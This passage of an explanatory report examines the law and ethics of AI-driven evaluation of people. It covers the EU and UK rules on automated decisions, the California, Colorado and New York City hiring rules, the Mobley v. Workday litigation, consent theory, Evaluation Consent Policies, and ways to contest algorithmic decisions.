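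Ambassadors of the member states agreed on the Council's position on October 21, 2026. The text is 179 pages long, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, and mentions no change to Article 22. This is weak evidence that the Council stayed close to the existing rule, and it does not show whether the Council kept the sentence in the May introduction. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The German objections it describes concerned cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment.

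Parliament has not yet taken a position. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments and that the camps still disagreed widely in early October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Until the two agree, the current Articles 15 and 22 remain in force.

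The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. Employers may now make solely automated decisions on almost any legal ground, and strict limits remain only for decisions based on sensitive data. Employers must tell people about solely automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Many British employers overestimate their staff's involvement, so they are unlikely to offer safeguards they don't think the law requires.

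### Companies and private persons

The GDPR protects only living people. A construction firm that loses a contract because a model rated it unreliable has no right to see the rating under Article 15 or to contest the decision under Article 22. A builder who trades under their own name has both rights, because information about the business is also information about the person. The AI Act adds little protection for firms, since its high-risk categories for hiring, education and credit concern individuals. Such a company has to rely on its contracts, competition law or defamation law.

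The duties do not apply to individuals who use data for purely personal or household purposes. A homeowner who asks a chatbot whether a builder is honest, and then hires somebody else, owes the builder no notice or explanation. The exemption no longer applies if the homeowner posts the answer on a public website, because in *Lindqvist* (2003) the CJEU held that publishing information about people to the whole internet is not a household activity. The chatbot's operator cannot use the exemption because it is a business, so a builder who thinks the answer is false can complain to the operator.

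## State rules and discrimination suits in the United States

No federal law gives Americans a general right like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. From January 1, 2027, California and Colorado will each give job applicants part of such a right. Both states' rules cover software that uses personal information to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place at college. They protect only individuals, so a company that loses a contract because of a model's rating has no recourse under them. The two states differ most in how much human involvement exempts a decision from the rules.

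### When each state's rules apply

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) bind mainly larger for-profit companies. The part on automated decisions applies when technology replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they:

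- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The agency's first proposal, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. This would probably have included many scores that a recruiter reads carefully.

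Colorado passed a general AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The rules apply even if a recruiter is fully involved. The National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) nevertheless calls the new law narrower than the old one, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems.

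An applicant may find it hard to show that a score affected the outcome. The employer can argue that the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway, which the applicant can't easily disprove. Colorado's attorney general has the power to settle such questions with examples and presumptions. The attorney general's draft rules went to a public hearing in October 2026.

Colorado also exempts tools that only summarize or organize information for a person to review. An AI summary of an interview would usually be exempt, even if it left out the candidate's best answer and the hiring manager never opened the transcript. Another exemption covers general-purpose chatbots whose usage policies forbid using them for such decisions, as long as nobody has marketed, configured or "intended" them for that purpose. A recruiter who asks a chatbot for a percentage match arguably intends it for that purpose,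 so the employer cannot count on this exemption.

### One rejection under both sets of rules

Suppose a vendor's model scores the backend engineer 59.5 out of 100, and a recruiter reads the score before rejecting the engineer. Colorado's rules apply if the score contributed to the rejection. California's rules on automated decisions apply if the recruiter only checked that 59.5 was below 60, but not if the recruiter understood what the score measured, read the résumé and was free to interview the engineer anyway.

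| | California, recruiter only checks the score | California, recruiter properly reviews the case | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before scoring | The specific decision, how the system works, and the applicant's rights | General privacy notice | A statement that the employer uses such a system; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Opt-out | Yes, unless the employer offers an appeal or an exception applies | No | No |
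| Notice after rejection | None required | None required | Within 30 days, the system's role and how to learn more |
| Access on request | The system's logic, the outcome and how the employer used the output | Stored personal information | The system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data |
| Correction | Inaccurate personal information | Inaccurate personal information | Inaccurate facts, but not scores |
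| Human review | Only if the employer offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | No further review | Yes, if "commercially reasonable" |

The middle column is better for applicants than it looks. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people's ordinary right to see their personal information covers inferences a company draws about them. The engineer should therefore be able to request a stored score even if a careful recruiter made the decision, much as European applicants can under Article 15 of the GDPR.

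Colorado's advantage is that the employer must contact the engineer after the rejection, but the message doesn't have to include the score or the reasons for it. The engineer might learn that version 4.2 of a particular vendor's model used "application data" and still not know why the score was 59.5. The version number could, however, let rejected applicants find out that the same model had scored them all. Employers in both states may withhold trade secrets, though in Colorado they must tell the applicant when they do.

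A California employer has 45 days to answer a request for access, correction or an appeal, and can extend this to 90 if it explains the delay. Neither state requires the employer to hold the job open.

### Scores that applicants cannot correct or appeal

Colorado's law does not require employers to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the data used to score the engineer left out SQL, the engineer could have SQL added but could not demand a new score as part of the correction. This limit is arguably reasonable, because a right to correct scores could easily become a right to demand better ones. But the engineer must then rely on human review, which the employer owes only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

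The person reviewing a decision must have the power to override it and the right training. They must consider the primary evidence, such as the résumé, and not simply default to the system's output. An employer with 10,000 applications for 100 places probably wouldn't have to review all 9,900 rejections. If 5% of the rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the total would be about 250 hours, or six weeks' work for one person. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on review by January 1, and a clear statement of what counts as commercially reasonable would help applicants more than almost anything else in them.

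Colorado's general privacy law excludes job applicants. Senate Bill 26-189 lifts that exclusion for the right to correct data, but does not mention the right to see it. The legislature presumably meant applicants to have both rights, because employers must give them instructions for requesting their data. But an employer could argue from the bill's wording that applicants have no right to see the data they may correct.

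California's right to correction has no exception for scores. An employer can refuse to correct information that is more likely than not accurate, and it considers whether the information is objective or subjective when deciding this. It could probably refuse to change a properly calculated score of 59.5. The applicant has a stronger case when disputing facts the employer got from someone else. If the employer has no documents to support those facts, the applicant's word may be enough.

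The main limit on California's opt-out and appeal rights is an exception for hiring. An employer need not offer either if it uses the system solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and if the system "works for the business's purpose" and does not unlawfully discriminate. Most employers that score résumés will want to rely on this exception. The regulations do not define "works", and since researchers have rarely compared language models' scores with later job performance, an employer may have little evidence that its system meets this condition. The requirement that the system be used solely to assess ability could be harder to meet. The applicants suing Eightfold allege that its score takes account of how likely a person is to join the company, which is different from their ability to do the job.

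An employer that relies on the exception must name it in the notice it gives before scoring, and must still answer requests for access. The engineer could therefore find out how a model produced the 59.5 but have no right to ask a person to reconsider it.

### Enforcement, and New York City's experience

Applicants cannot sue an employer for breaking Colorado's or California's rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the rules and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. Californians can complain to the state's privacy agency, which can investigate and impose fines.

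New York City regulates hiring software through a public agency. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that replace or substantially assist an employer's judgment. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age. Fines range from $500 for a first violation to $1,500.

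Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides human judgment, so an employer can avoid the audit by concluding that its recruiters give more weight to something else. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and an outsider can't tell which.

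The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city's consumer protection department relied on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's information line with test complaints, staff misdirected 75% of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The number of complaints is a poor measure of employers' compliance because a candidate who never received a notice would not know there was anything to complain about.

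Enforcement in Colorado also depends on the attorney general finding out about violations. But employers there must send a message after every rejection that a covered system influenced, so an investigator can ask for copies. Employers must also keep their records for three years.

### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California has since added a law that covers people who already have jobs but not applicants. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 947, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. In 2025 he vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and, as HR Dive reported, would have required employers to give workers advance notice of automated systems.

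Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must disregard the system's output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employee then receives a written notice that names a person to contact, and can ask for a description of the data about them. Once the state's labor commissioner or a public prosecutor shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. The penalty is $500 per violation.

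A weakness of the duty to corroborate is that the reviewer may use the same data as the software. If a faulty log shows that a warehouse worker was idle for an hour, the software and the reviewer can both read the log correctly and still be wrong about the worker.

### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants who want to go to court themselves have to use older laws against discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software and been rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. A suit against each employer would have covered only one or two rejections, but Workday, unlike an employer, could object that it had never been in a position to hire him.

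In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) to go ahead. Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. In one example, he applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Lin did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, and she dismissed the claim that it had discriminated intentionally.

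Eightfold similarly argues, under credit reporting law, that it only supplies software for employers to use. Under Lin's reasoning, that defense is weaker against a discrimination claim, because handing a task to an agent is what makes the agent liable.

The parties next disputed who else could join the suit. Four more people over 40 told the court they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and been turned down almost every time. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group for the age claim (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). The group consists of people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations".

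Workday replied that nobody fits this description because it does not recommend or screen out applicants. But it had told the plaintiffs that one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to compare an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Employers can switch the tool off. Lin reasoned that a "low" rating could count as denying someone a recommendation, and left open whether a "fair" rating would.

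Workday also argued that employers use its tools differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin held that neither point mattered at this stage, because everybody shared the same central question of whether the recommendation system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage. The plaintiffs only had to make substantial allegations that they were in a similar position. Once both sides have gathered evidence, Workday can ask the court to break up the group, and the judge will then examine much more closely whether the plaintiffs' positions are similar.

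Preliminary approval meant that other applicants could be told about the case. Workday suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Eligible applicants had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb. The age discrimination law requires people to opt in, so anyone who missed the notice stayed out of the case. The notice was probably the first sign for many recipients that Workday's AI might have assessed them.

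In January 2026 Workday challenged the legal basis of the age claim. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbids employers to classify "employees" in ways that harm them because of age, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have read this as giving applicants no claim for disparate impact. The best argument for that reading is that Congress added applicants to the matching sentence of the main civil rights law in 1972 but not to the age law. The opposing argument is that a law meant to help older people find work would be odd if it did not cover the rules that keep them from being hired. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which represents older Americans, supported Mobley. Lin refused to dismiss the claim in 2026, but none of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates.

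### What a group claim can do that an appeal cannot

A disparate impact claim challenges the method used to decide on all applicants, whereas an appeal seeks review of one decision. The plaintiffs do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, but they must show a significant gap between groups, identify a specific practice and prove that it caused the gap.

Suppose 1,000 applicants over 40 and 1,000 younger ones apply through the same software, which recommends 20% of the older group and 30% of the younger. The older group's rate is two-thirds of the younger group's, well below the four-fifths that regulators use as a rule of thumb. If age made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. At one employer with ten applicants in each group, the same rates would mean two recommendations against three, a difference that could easily be chance.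 This is why it matters that Lin treated Workday's system as one policy rather than as thousands of employers' separate choices.

If the software had recommended older applicants at the same rate as younger ones, it would have recommended 100 more of them, but nobody can say which 100. Each of the 800 who were turned down could appeal, and a conscientious reviewer could find a plausible reason to uphold every rejection.

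After the plaintiffs have shown a gap, the employer can defend the practice. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, a practice that especially disadvantages one race or sex must be necessary for safe and effective job performance. One that disadvantages older applicants needs only a reasonable basis other than age, which is easier to prove. Either way, the employer has to explain what the score is for, which it never has to do for an applicant who merely asks why they were rejected. A court can also order the employer to stop using the practice, which would help future applicants.

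The claim does not help the engineer if the model overlooked SQL, unless such mistakes fall mostly on a protected group. Winning does not get anyone the job they missed. Under the main civil rights law, victims of unintentional discrimination can recover lost pay but not damages for distress.

Combining data from many employers can also hurt applicants, because combined figures can hide gaps in particular positions, as they did with the pymetrics software. Workday was therefore right that effects can differ between employers. If the effects of its own software differ in this way, the plaintiffs could lose on the combined figures even though some employers' versions are discriminatory.

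### The dispute over disparate impact

The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required high school diplomas and test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well, and these requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones. Congress wrote the doctrine into the main civil rights law in 1991.

The federal government has stopped using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to eliminate it, Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. According to the order, the doctrine pushes employers to discriminate by balancing their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley against Workday and cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms, but it later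 deleted that guidance.

By 2026 the Justice Department and fourteen state attorneys general openly disagreed about disparate impact doctrine. The objection that it encourages racial balancing has some merit. An employer afraid of a statistical test may adjust its results instead of asking whether its criteria make sense, and the résumé audits suggest that some developers overcorrected when they tried to remove bias. But an employer can answer a disparate impact claim by showing that its criteria predict good work, without balancing its results by race. The doctrine also matters more for software than for human managers. A model has no motive that a plaintiff could prove, so without disparate impact, a vendor whose system accidentally disadvantaged a group would face little risk under federal discrimination law.

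An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted few or no new federal cases and more cases from state agencies and private lawyers. Private suits are harder for the people who bring them. The EEOC can investigate a company's selection rates before anyone goes to court, whereas Mobley had to get past a motion to dismiss by relying on his own rejections.

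State law is therefore becoming more important. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* distinguishes California's civil rights rules for automated hiring tools from the privacy agency's rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Colorado's new law creates no new right to sue, but it determines who pays when an applicant wins under the state's existing discrimination laws. The court will divide fault between the vendor and the employer. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the system as the vendor intended or advertised, and contracts that shift one party's share of the damages to the other are generally void. A vendor that markets a tool for ranking applicants could not escape liability in Colorado just because the employer made the final decision.

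## When consent to an evaluation means something

Most of the laws described so far let an employer evaluate applicants without their permission. American credit reporting law requires written authorization for an employment report, but an applicant who refuses can expect not to get the job. Philosophers have long argued about whether agreement on such terms counts as consent. They have done so mainly in medical ethics, because doctors and researchers need permission for much of what they do to people.

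### The conditions of valid consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as valid when a person capable of making the decision agrees voluntarily and with enough information. Philosophers disagree about whether the person must also understand the information. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything the other side had to disclose. In medical research, participants can withdraw at any time.

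Employers can meet the information condition fairly easily, with a few sentences telling applicants that a language model will score their résumés, what criteria it will use, who will see the score and how long the employer will keep it. Applicants don't need to know how the model works, just as patients in a drug trial don't need to know the history of their disease. It also doesn't matter much that nobody can predict the score. Bioethicists accept consent to a trial of a drug whose side effects are still unknown, as long as the researchers hide nothing. An employer doesn't meet that standard if it knows its model often misreads résumés and doesn't tell applicants.

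An applicant can only partly withdraw consent. They could have a vendor delete a stored profile before the next employer uses it, but withdrawing consent does not reverse a rejection that has already happened.

Voluntariness is the hardest condition to meet. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are, or than they should be, unless they consent. An employer that won't consider anyone who refuses to be evaluated by its model arguably coerces nobody, because the applicant had no job there to lose. But if every applicant is entitled to have a person read their résumé, withholding that from those who refuse the model is a threat, because it would leave them worse off than they should be. Few people think employers owe applicants that much, though.

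Some philosophers argue that consent can be involuntary even without a threat, if the person has no decent alternative. The encyclopedia's example is a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial. But a rich patient who must choose between a drug with nasty side effects and death has no decent alternative either, and hardly anyone would call her consent invalid.

The applicant is closer to the poor man. The rich patient can't get the drug without its side effects, but the employer chose to make the job depend on the model and could separate the two. If the researchers gave the poor man the drug whether or not he joined the trial, his decision would be more voluntary. An employer can likewise have a person read the résumé of anyone who declines the model, much as authors at ICML could ask for reviewers who didn't use one. If 5% of applicants declined at the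 British company with 10,000 applications, reading their résumés at five minutes each would take about 42 hours.

The alternative must also be as good as evaluation by the model. A recruiter might suspect that applicants who decline that evaluation have something to hide. The employer could prevent this by mixing their résumés with some from applicants who accepted it, and not telling the recruiter which are which.

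### Consent between employers and workers in Europe

European regulators set a stricter test for consent than most philosophers' definitions of coercion do. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted jointly, treat consent as invalid if people feel compelled to give it or will suffer for refusing. Their examples of requests that workers can't freely refuse include an employer asking them to fill out assessment forms. The guidelines cover "current or future employees", so they apply to applicants too.

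The board allows an exception if refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew works in part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends. By the same standard, applicants who refuse to have a model screen their résumés would need an equally good chance at the job.

Under this test, a reasonable fear of being penalized for refusing can invalidate consent, even if the employer never intended to penalize anyone. That seems right for hiring, because an applicant who refuses and is then rejected can't find out whether the refusal was the reason.

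Greece's data protection regulator fined the accounting firm PwC for relying on its staff's consent to use their data, as Birketts' *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data* reports. Blake Morgan's *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent as a basis* lists the legal grounds the regulator identified instead, such as performing the employment contract, meeting a legal obligation or pursuing the company's legitimate interest in running smoothly.

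An employer without valid consent may therefore be allowed to evaluate people, but it has to show why the evaluation is necessary. That requirement arguably protects applicants better than a signature would, because nearly everyone who wants the job will sign, even if the evaluation is unnecessary or badly designed.

### Forms that people don't read

Even when people are free to refuse, they rarely read what they agree to. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join an invented social network called NameDrop. About 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service let NameDrop share data with employers and the National Security Agency, and demanded a first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants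 missed these clauses. On average, people who rejected the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted. Reading the terms may have led them to refuse, or wary people may read more.

*Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar, 2024) found that the policies of 57 of 70 digital services would take at least an hour to read. A job applicant has more at stake than someone joining a social network and may read more carefully. But if each employer's policy took an hour to read, someone who applied for 50 jobs would need more than a week of full-time reading.

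*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) argues that most consent to the use of personal data is fictitious. American companies commonly post a notice and treat silence as agreement. The GDPR requires organizations that rely on consent to get a clear yes, but when thousands of them ask, people stop considering each request. Solove, a law professor, doubts that better forms would help, because people don't read long ones and short ones leave out what matters. In a book excerpt on the TeachPrivacy blog, he writes that after 25 years of studying privacy, "I still don't know enough to make thoughtful privacy choices".

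Some companies prefer that people not understand what they are consenting to. Weingarden (2025), Tufts University's privacy officer, writes in *Consent and Consent Theater* that people have told him more than once, "if they understand what we want to do, they won't consent."

Solove wants the law to treat such consent as weak permission and to impose four duties on organizations that rely on it. They would have to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, avoid unreasonable risks and put the interests of the people who consented ahead of their own. The first three duties suit evaluations well. For example, a vendor that used a résumé submitted for one job to build a profile for other employers would violate most applicants' expectations. The fourth, a duty of loyalty, doesn't fit because a vendor that ranks applicants can't put every applicant's interests first.

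People who are asked for consent must also judge risks they can't assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses studies of anonymized health records, where the main danger is a security breach. Few patients can estimate that danger, so technical and legal safeguards may protect them better than a consent form. Job applicants likewise can't estimate how often a model misreads résumés or tell whether it disadvantages people over 40, so an audit would help them more than a consent form.

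Unread notices still have some value because other people can hold a company to them. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken promises in privacy policies as deceptive. Kistler and Bhaumik, the applicants suing Eightfold, drew much of their account of its data sources from the company's privacy policy.

### Judging people without asking them

Outside medicine and data protection, people judge each other all the time without permission, and much of public life depends on it. If subjects could refuse, bad restaurants would turn away critics and corrupt mayors would turn away reporters. The remaining reviews would mostly be of those who expected praise.

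John Stuart Mill defended this freedom in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought we are free to "act upon our unfavourable opinion of any one" by avoiding that person, and that we may even have a duty to caution others. But he added that we should not "parade the avoidance".

In *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*, the American law professor Volokh (2000) describes the right to control information about oneself as "a right to have the government stop you from speaking about me". He argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, generally rules out such a right, but he accepts one large exception, for promises. A court can hold a doctor to a promise of confidentiality because the doctor agreed to it.

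Volokh also shows how a rule much milder than a veto could suppress criticism. He imagines a law that requires a buyer who publishes a negative article about a product to give the seller equal space to reply. A reviewer could avoid this duty only by telling the seller the real purpose of the purchase and getting a written waiver. Many sellers would then refuse to deal with reviewers, and fewer hostile reviews would appear.

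Judging people used to take effort, so most private people escaped close attention. With a language model, somebody could evaluate all 50,000 residents of a town for $1,500, at three cents each, and keep the results indefinitely. The model could also combine an old forum post, a court record and a list of past addresses into a profile that no neighbor would have had the patience to put together. A second model might repeat the first one's mistakes, because models tend to make similar errors. People who want a consent requirement can argue that the freedom to judge others was tolerable only because of the practical limits on human judgment.

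The best argument against requiring consent is that cheap evaluation helps people who could never afford an investigator. A tenant can check a landlord's record, and a small donor can check a charity's accounts. It would be odd to let the donor read ten public documents and form an opinion but forbid a program to do the same. A consent requirement would also mostly restrain honest evaluators, since those who keep their evaluations secret would be hard to catch.

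This answer is convincing for public conduct. The worries about scale and permanence are real, but expiry dates and corrections would address them without letting anyone veto criticism. The answer is much weaker for compiled private data, where people can reasonably object to the collection itself. Requiring consent to collect such data limits what others can learn about a person, but leaves them free to judge that person on what they already know.

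American law already contains some narrow restrictions of this kind. *Free Speech and Doxing*, by Volokh and Bambauer, discusses a decision by New Jersey's highest court upholding a law that lets judges and police officers demand that nobody publish their home addresses online. A duty to give notice raises a different question from a ban on publication. Volokh's argument concerned only restrictions on communication, so he left out the rule that credit bureaus notify people about reports.

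### Evaluation Consent Policies

Some subjects want more criticism than politeness allows. In *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, Gooen (2025), a forecasting researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that charitable projects publish an "Evaluation Consent Policy" stating that others may evaluate them and on what terms. He would let anyone online, friend or enemy, candidly review one of his own projects, including with language models.

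The model for the idea is Creative Commons, a set of standard licenses that let authors tell the public how it may reuse their work. The owner of a project could choose among terms such as these:

- Evaluators may not break the law, or lie, cheat or steal to get information.
- The consent lasts for three years, or begins only after five.
- Only certain people may evaluate the project. The owner might exclude inflammatory journalists, for example.
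- Anyone who relies on the policy must accept criticism of their own evaluation on terms at least as permissive. Creative Commons has a similar condition, called "share-alike".
- The evaluation must score below 6 out of 10 when Claude, Anthropic's language model, rates how unnecessarily inflammatory it is.

The share-alike term is probably the most useful one for evaluations by language models. Someone who publishes a careless evaluation that took a minute to produce would have agreed in advance to let others examine it just as closely. The tone threshold needs more detail to work. Because a model's scores vary between runs, a policy should name the version of Claude, the exact prompt and the number of runs to average. It should also allow for the possibility that a model rates a fair but damning evaluation as inflammatory.

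One objection Gooen answers is that nobody needs such a policy, because people may already criticize whatever they want. He agrees that they may, but thinks criticism often breaks social norms, and that many people get upset about negative comments even when positive ones accompany them. An Evaluation Consent Policy mainly reassures critics, unlike a Creative Commons license, which permits copying that copyright law would otherwise forbid.

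The other objection is that the owners could publish a policy and still attack their critics. Gooen concedes that a policy would not fully solve the problem. Nobody would believe a boss known for cruelty, but people would believe many other groups, and they could keep track of who broke their word. He expects the idea to work less well for Open Philanthropy, a large funder, because critics might fear that it would say nothing in public and later refuse to fund them. Critics would never find out about such retaliation, so nobody could record it as a broken promise.

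Some forum users think small charitable projects already get too much criticism. *calebp's Shortform* argues that public criticism discourages people from starting projects, and that there are almost no clear examples of criticism improving a project. Gooen disputed this. A voluntary policy of inviting criticism partly avoids the disagreement, because founders who dread criticism don't have to adopt one. But badly run projects are the least likely to invite criticism, so critics shouldn't treat the absence of a policy as a refusal. A founder also can't consent for the project's employees or the people it helps.

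### Three defaults for a charity and a private person

Suppose a donor wants a model to evaluate a charity with five employees, using its published accounts and reports. A vendor wants to compile a profile of a backend engineer who isn't looking for a job, using old forum posts and public records. Neither the charity nor the engineer has published a policy on being evaluated.

If a donor needed a charity's permission to evaluate it, a charity that had wasted its money could refuse. An opt-out would give the same veto to any charity that knew about it. It is better for the donor to evaluate the charity without asking, then tell it the result and invite a reply. The charity could point out, for instance, that the model had used accounts from two years earlier. Waiting until after the evaluation to contact the charity keeps the notice from becoming a request for permission.

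Replies take time, however. If 30 donors a month each sent an evaluation that took an hour to check, the checking would take one of the five employees most of a week. It would be reasonable to expect notice only when someone publishes an evaluation or uses it to decide on a large grant. The charity could answer everyone else with a public page of corrections.

Asking the engineer first works well, because no job depends on the answer and the engineer loses nothing by refusing. The vendor would have to treat silence as a refusal, or the engineer would face the flood of requests that Solove describes. An opt-out, which California offers in some cases, protects only people who find out about it in time. Weingarden compares this to forfeiture, in which people lose a right by failing to assert it, even if they never knew they had it. Notice and a chance to reply would be worse than being asked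 first, because the engineer might have to explain a ten-year-old post about an illness to a company that had no need to know.

The engineer's permission matters less when a model evaluates something the engineer did in public. If the engineer publishes a guide to databases, anyone should be free to have a model review it.

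## Explanations, corrections and human review

An applicant who had no real chance to refuse an evaluation can still try to change its result. If the backend engineer scores 59.5 and needs 60 for an interview, the sensible next step depends on whether the engineer lacks SQL skills or the model failed to count them.

### Changing the facts or disputing the result

Algorithmic recourse helps the engineer who lacks the skill. Let x stand for the facts about the engineer, f(x) for the decision that the model and the pass mark together produce, and c(x, x′) for the burden on the engineer, in money, time and effort, of changing x to x′. Algorithmic recourse means finding the x′ with the smallest c(x, x′) for which f(x′) is an interview.

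Computer scientists often look for a counterfactual explanation instead, which Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define as the input closest to x that changes the model's output. The closest input isn't always the easiest for a person to achieve. Adding "SQL" to a résumé changes only three letters, but learning SQL takes months. Other changes, such as becoming five years younger, are impossible.

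An engineer who contests a rejection offers evidence that the model's decision was wrong for them as they already are, without having to change anything about themselves. Advice on how to improve is no substitute, because it assumes that the rejection was correct.

### Errors that justify reversing a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give contestation a formal definition by comparing three decisions. Applied to hiring, they are:

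- The normatively correct decision accepts an applicant who would in fact do the job well.
- The epistemically correct decision accepts an applicant if p(x) > τ. Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with the facts x would do well, and τ is the lowest probability the employer accepts.
- The actual decision accepts an applicant if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability, and x̃ is the employer's record of the facts, including any mistakes.

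A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the right decision given the facts, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the right decision given the available evidence. An excellent engineer rejected for a thin résumé may have only a normative complaint, because the employer judged the available evidence properly and was unlucky.

Common explanation methods provide weak grounds for either complaint. Suppose an employer tells the engineer that an extra year of experience would have lowered the score. That seems absurd, but Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when common sense is right, an explanation that conflicts with it shows only that the model is wrong about some similar case. The error could concern somebody with a similar résumé, and the engineer's own rejection could still be correct.

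They identify three kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision. The simplest is a factual error whose correction changes the outcome. To find such an error, people need to see the data about them and have what-if access, which lets them run the model on altered inputs a limited number of times.

People can also present overruling evidence, which is information the model did not use. If software flags a student's work for cheating, the student could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a perfect model would on average make no more mistakes with extra evidence than without it. But real applicants leave out evidence that hurts them, so a reviewer should be a little more skeptical than the theorem implies.

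The remaining ground for human review is that models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, because developers make arbitrary choices in training. If 70 of 100 such models reject an applicant and 30 accept, either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of deciding this case wrongly. That figure is the risk in picking a model, and the applicant's rejection may still have been right, but it is a good reason to have a person look at the case.

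An employer that rents a language model can't retrain it 100 times. It could run a résumé through several equally sensible versions of its prompt and send the case to a person if the decision changes. An unchanged decision could still be wrong, because language models tend to make similar mistakes.

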